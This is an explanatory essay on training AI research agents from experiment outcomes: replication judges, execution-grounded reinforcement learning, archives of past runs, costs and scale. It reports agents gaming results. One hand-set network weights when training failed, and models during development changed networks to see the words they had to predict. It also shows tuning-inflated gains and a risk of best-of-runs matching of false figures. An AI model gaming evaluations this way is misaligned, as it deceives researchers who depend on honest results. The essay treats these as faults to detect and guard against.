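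The judge allows for some honest failure. In a task about how language models learn facts, an agent can get full marks for the claim if it reproduces most of the findings and clearly flags the rest. In a task comparing two network designs, a different result is acceptable if the smaller scale caused it and the agent admits the discrepancy. Neither set of instructions clearly offers full marks for showing that a paper's main claim is wrong.

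The judge also seems to give faked results low scores. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a prompt for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback. The final prompt included the advice that "an honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match". But an agent that copies a paper's unfair baseline isn't faking a result, because the original experiment used the same baseline.

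Persistence can also be a problem when the paper is wrong. In one task, training failed and the coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network that worked. That was good science because the published result was presumably right. When the published result is false, an agent that keeps changing the training until it reproduces the figure is choosing the best of several runs.

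Falck and colleagues acknowledge that some results won't replicate, but they think they have mostly avoided this problem so far by choosing highly cited papers. Papers from three leading conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year, but the researchers say using them would require judges that recognise when a result doesn't replicate and agents that report it honestly.

Falck and colleagues already have some material for testing this. For ten papers, they had a model write one version that kept the claim but used a different dataset, and another that changed the claim, usually to its opposite. One rewritten paper claims that a standard component of the Adam optimizer is unnecessary. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 rewritten tasks, which they describe as weak evidence that Faraday is better at innovation. But the reversed figures didn't come from real experiments, so a high score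 for matching one would be a bad sign. It would be more useful to count how often each agent reported that its results contradicted the figure.

### Rewarding an agent for better results

A reward can also come from running new ideas, which have no published number to match. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study in which researchers carried out ideas from both people and models, suggested this kind of training. Si, Yang and colleagues tried it in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposed changes to a training program, another model wrote the code, and the reward depended on how well the resulting network performed.

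In one task, the ideas were ways to improve how a small model learns mathematics. Over 40 rounds of training, the ideas' average accuracy rose from 25% to 34%, but the accuracy of the best idea in each round did not improve. Ideas that crashed earned no reward, which favoured simple changes. In a second task, on pretraining, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end. The model proposing the ideas had learned to make safe suggestions, which are of some use to an engineer but not much use to a researcher looking for a better method.

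Measured results can be inflated too. Si and colleagues also ran a search in which models read the results of earlier ideas before proposing more. The best mathematics result, the highest validation score among 500 ideas, was 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved it by simplifying the standard algorithm and then tuning the settings carefully, while the baseline stayed fixed. The tuning was unequal, as in the example of the imaginary optimizer. A model trained on these outcomes might learn that the simpler algorithm adds 21 points, when much of the gain may have come from the tuning.

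During early development, the models also cheated several times by changing the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then fixed the evaluation settings and made the network produce one word at a time in the final test. A developer who trains on executed experiments therefore has to guard against some of the same faults as a reader of papers, but has the advantage of being able to inspect and rerun the code.

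### Records of past experiments

A model can also use outcomes without further training by reading them in its prompt. Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 choose three experiments to run from each group of 16 and measured how much improvement it lost by missing the best one. Records from the same setup reduced that loss by 58% on average, and records from other setups reduced it by 52%. In a longer test with eight rounds of choices, starting with records from the same setup raised the best improvement found by 16%, and starting with records from other setups raised it by 12%.

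*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026), a study led from Meta, describes a similar approach. A model read the plans, code and results of earlier attempts, then picked which new candidate to run. This raised a research agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, and letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. The gains are modest, but they required no training and no judgment about which papers to believe.

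Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, recommend keeping records of experiments that don't improve performance. They also warn that better predictions could concentrate advantages among organisations with large archives. Their paper is the closest thing to a public statement on the subject from a large company, but its records came from new experiments on public models, not from Amazon's product development. No laboratory appears to have published results from training a model on its own archive of successes and failures.

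Such an archive could be much better training data than the literature. A failed run doesn't have to interest a reviewer to be recorded, and a laboratory has good reason to tune its own baseline, since its work suffers if it switches to a worse method. But an archive still reflects its owners' choices about what to try, and some recorded failures will be due to bugs.

### Cost and coverage

The cheapest outcomes are also the least trustworthy. The GPU-hours below are new calculations from the published run times and totals, and they leave out the cost of the language models that wrote and judged code:

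| Source of outcomes | Number | Cost of each | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tables (Wen, Si and colleagues) | 6,000 pairs for training | Reading the papers | The paper reports that the idea won |
| Unpublished ideas (Wen, Si and colleagues) | 33 comparisons | 103 hours of expert work | The idea beat a baseline |
| Faraday's training attempts (Falck and colleagues) | About 53,000 | Up to 0.14 GPU-hours | A good rating from a judge who sees the paper's figure |
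| Pretraining ideas in reinforcement learning (Si and colleagues) | About 8,700 | Up to 3.3 GPU-hours | The idea lowers a small model's prediction error |
| Experimental records (Wang and colleagues) | 2,653 | 65 GPU-hours on average | The change improves on a fixed recipe |

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the records that Wang and colleagues collected would have cost about $500,000. New experiments can be cheaper than rerunning published ones because researchers choose experiments that fit their budget, but the results cover only the methods that someone decided to test.

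Changing the pretraining corpus can cover far more claims than training on outcomes. A developer can label or reweight every paper on arXiv, although most of those labels would be guesses. A developer training on outcomes might have a few thousand reliable answers and would have to hope that the model generalizes from them. But a developer can train a finished model on outcomes, whereas changing the corpus requires an expensive new pretraining run. Both approaches need fair tests, which are scarce. A fair test of an optimizer could provide both a label for its paper and an outcome for training.

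Choosing experiments well would yield more information from the same budget. Igoe and colleagues used their trained model to estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, then picked the most informative one. The first experiment chosen this way supplied about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best frontier model, but this was measured with one of their own trained models, which may favour the method. Measured by how quickly belief in the right answer grew, the method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than asking Opus 5 to choose. The trained model was no better than the others when asked directly which experiment to run.

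### Small experiments and large training runs

Most of these experiments are small. Si and colleagues tested each pretraining idea by training a network of 124 million parameters for up to 25 minutes, and they warn that the best ideas may not work at a larger scale. The pretraining records from Wang and colleagues come from models of 100 to 190 million parameters.

An optimizer's advantage can depend on model size. In the comparison by Wen, Hall and colleagues, Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as the models grew. An AI research model trained only on the small runs would learn a result that is true at that scale, but would give bad advice to an engineer with a large network. Testing each method at several sizes, and including the size in every question, would let the research model learn how the gain changes with size, though it would still have to extrapolate to the largest training runs.

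Falck and colleagues gave Faraday more resources, up to eight GPUs for eight hours. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on five of eight tasks, but with only one attempt each, and nobody had checked the judge against human ratings at that scale. This suggests that skill at running small experiments may carry over to larger ones, which is a separate question from whether a small experiment's result holds at a larger scale.

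Outcomes also become scarcer as experiments grow. The most compute-intensive records from Wang and colleagues came from reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and took about 400 GPU-hours each. They collected 149 of these and gave Opus 5 only 34 to learn from. Its rank correlation on the rest rose from 0.48 to 0.62, still the lowest of the five settings where it had records from the same setup.
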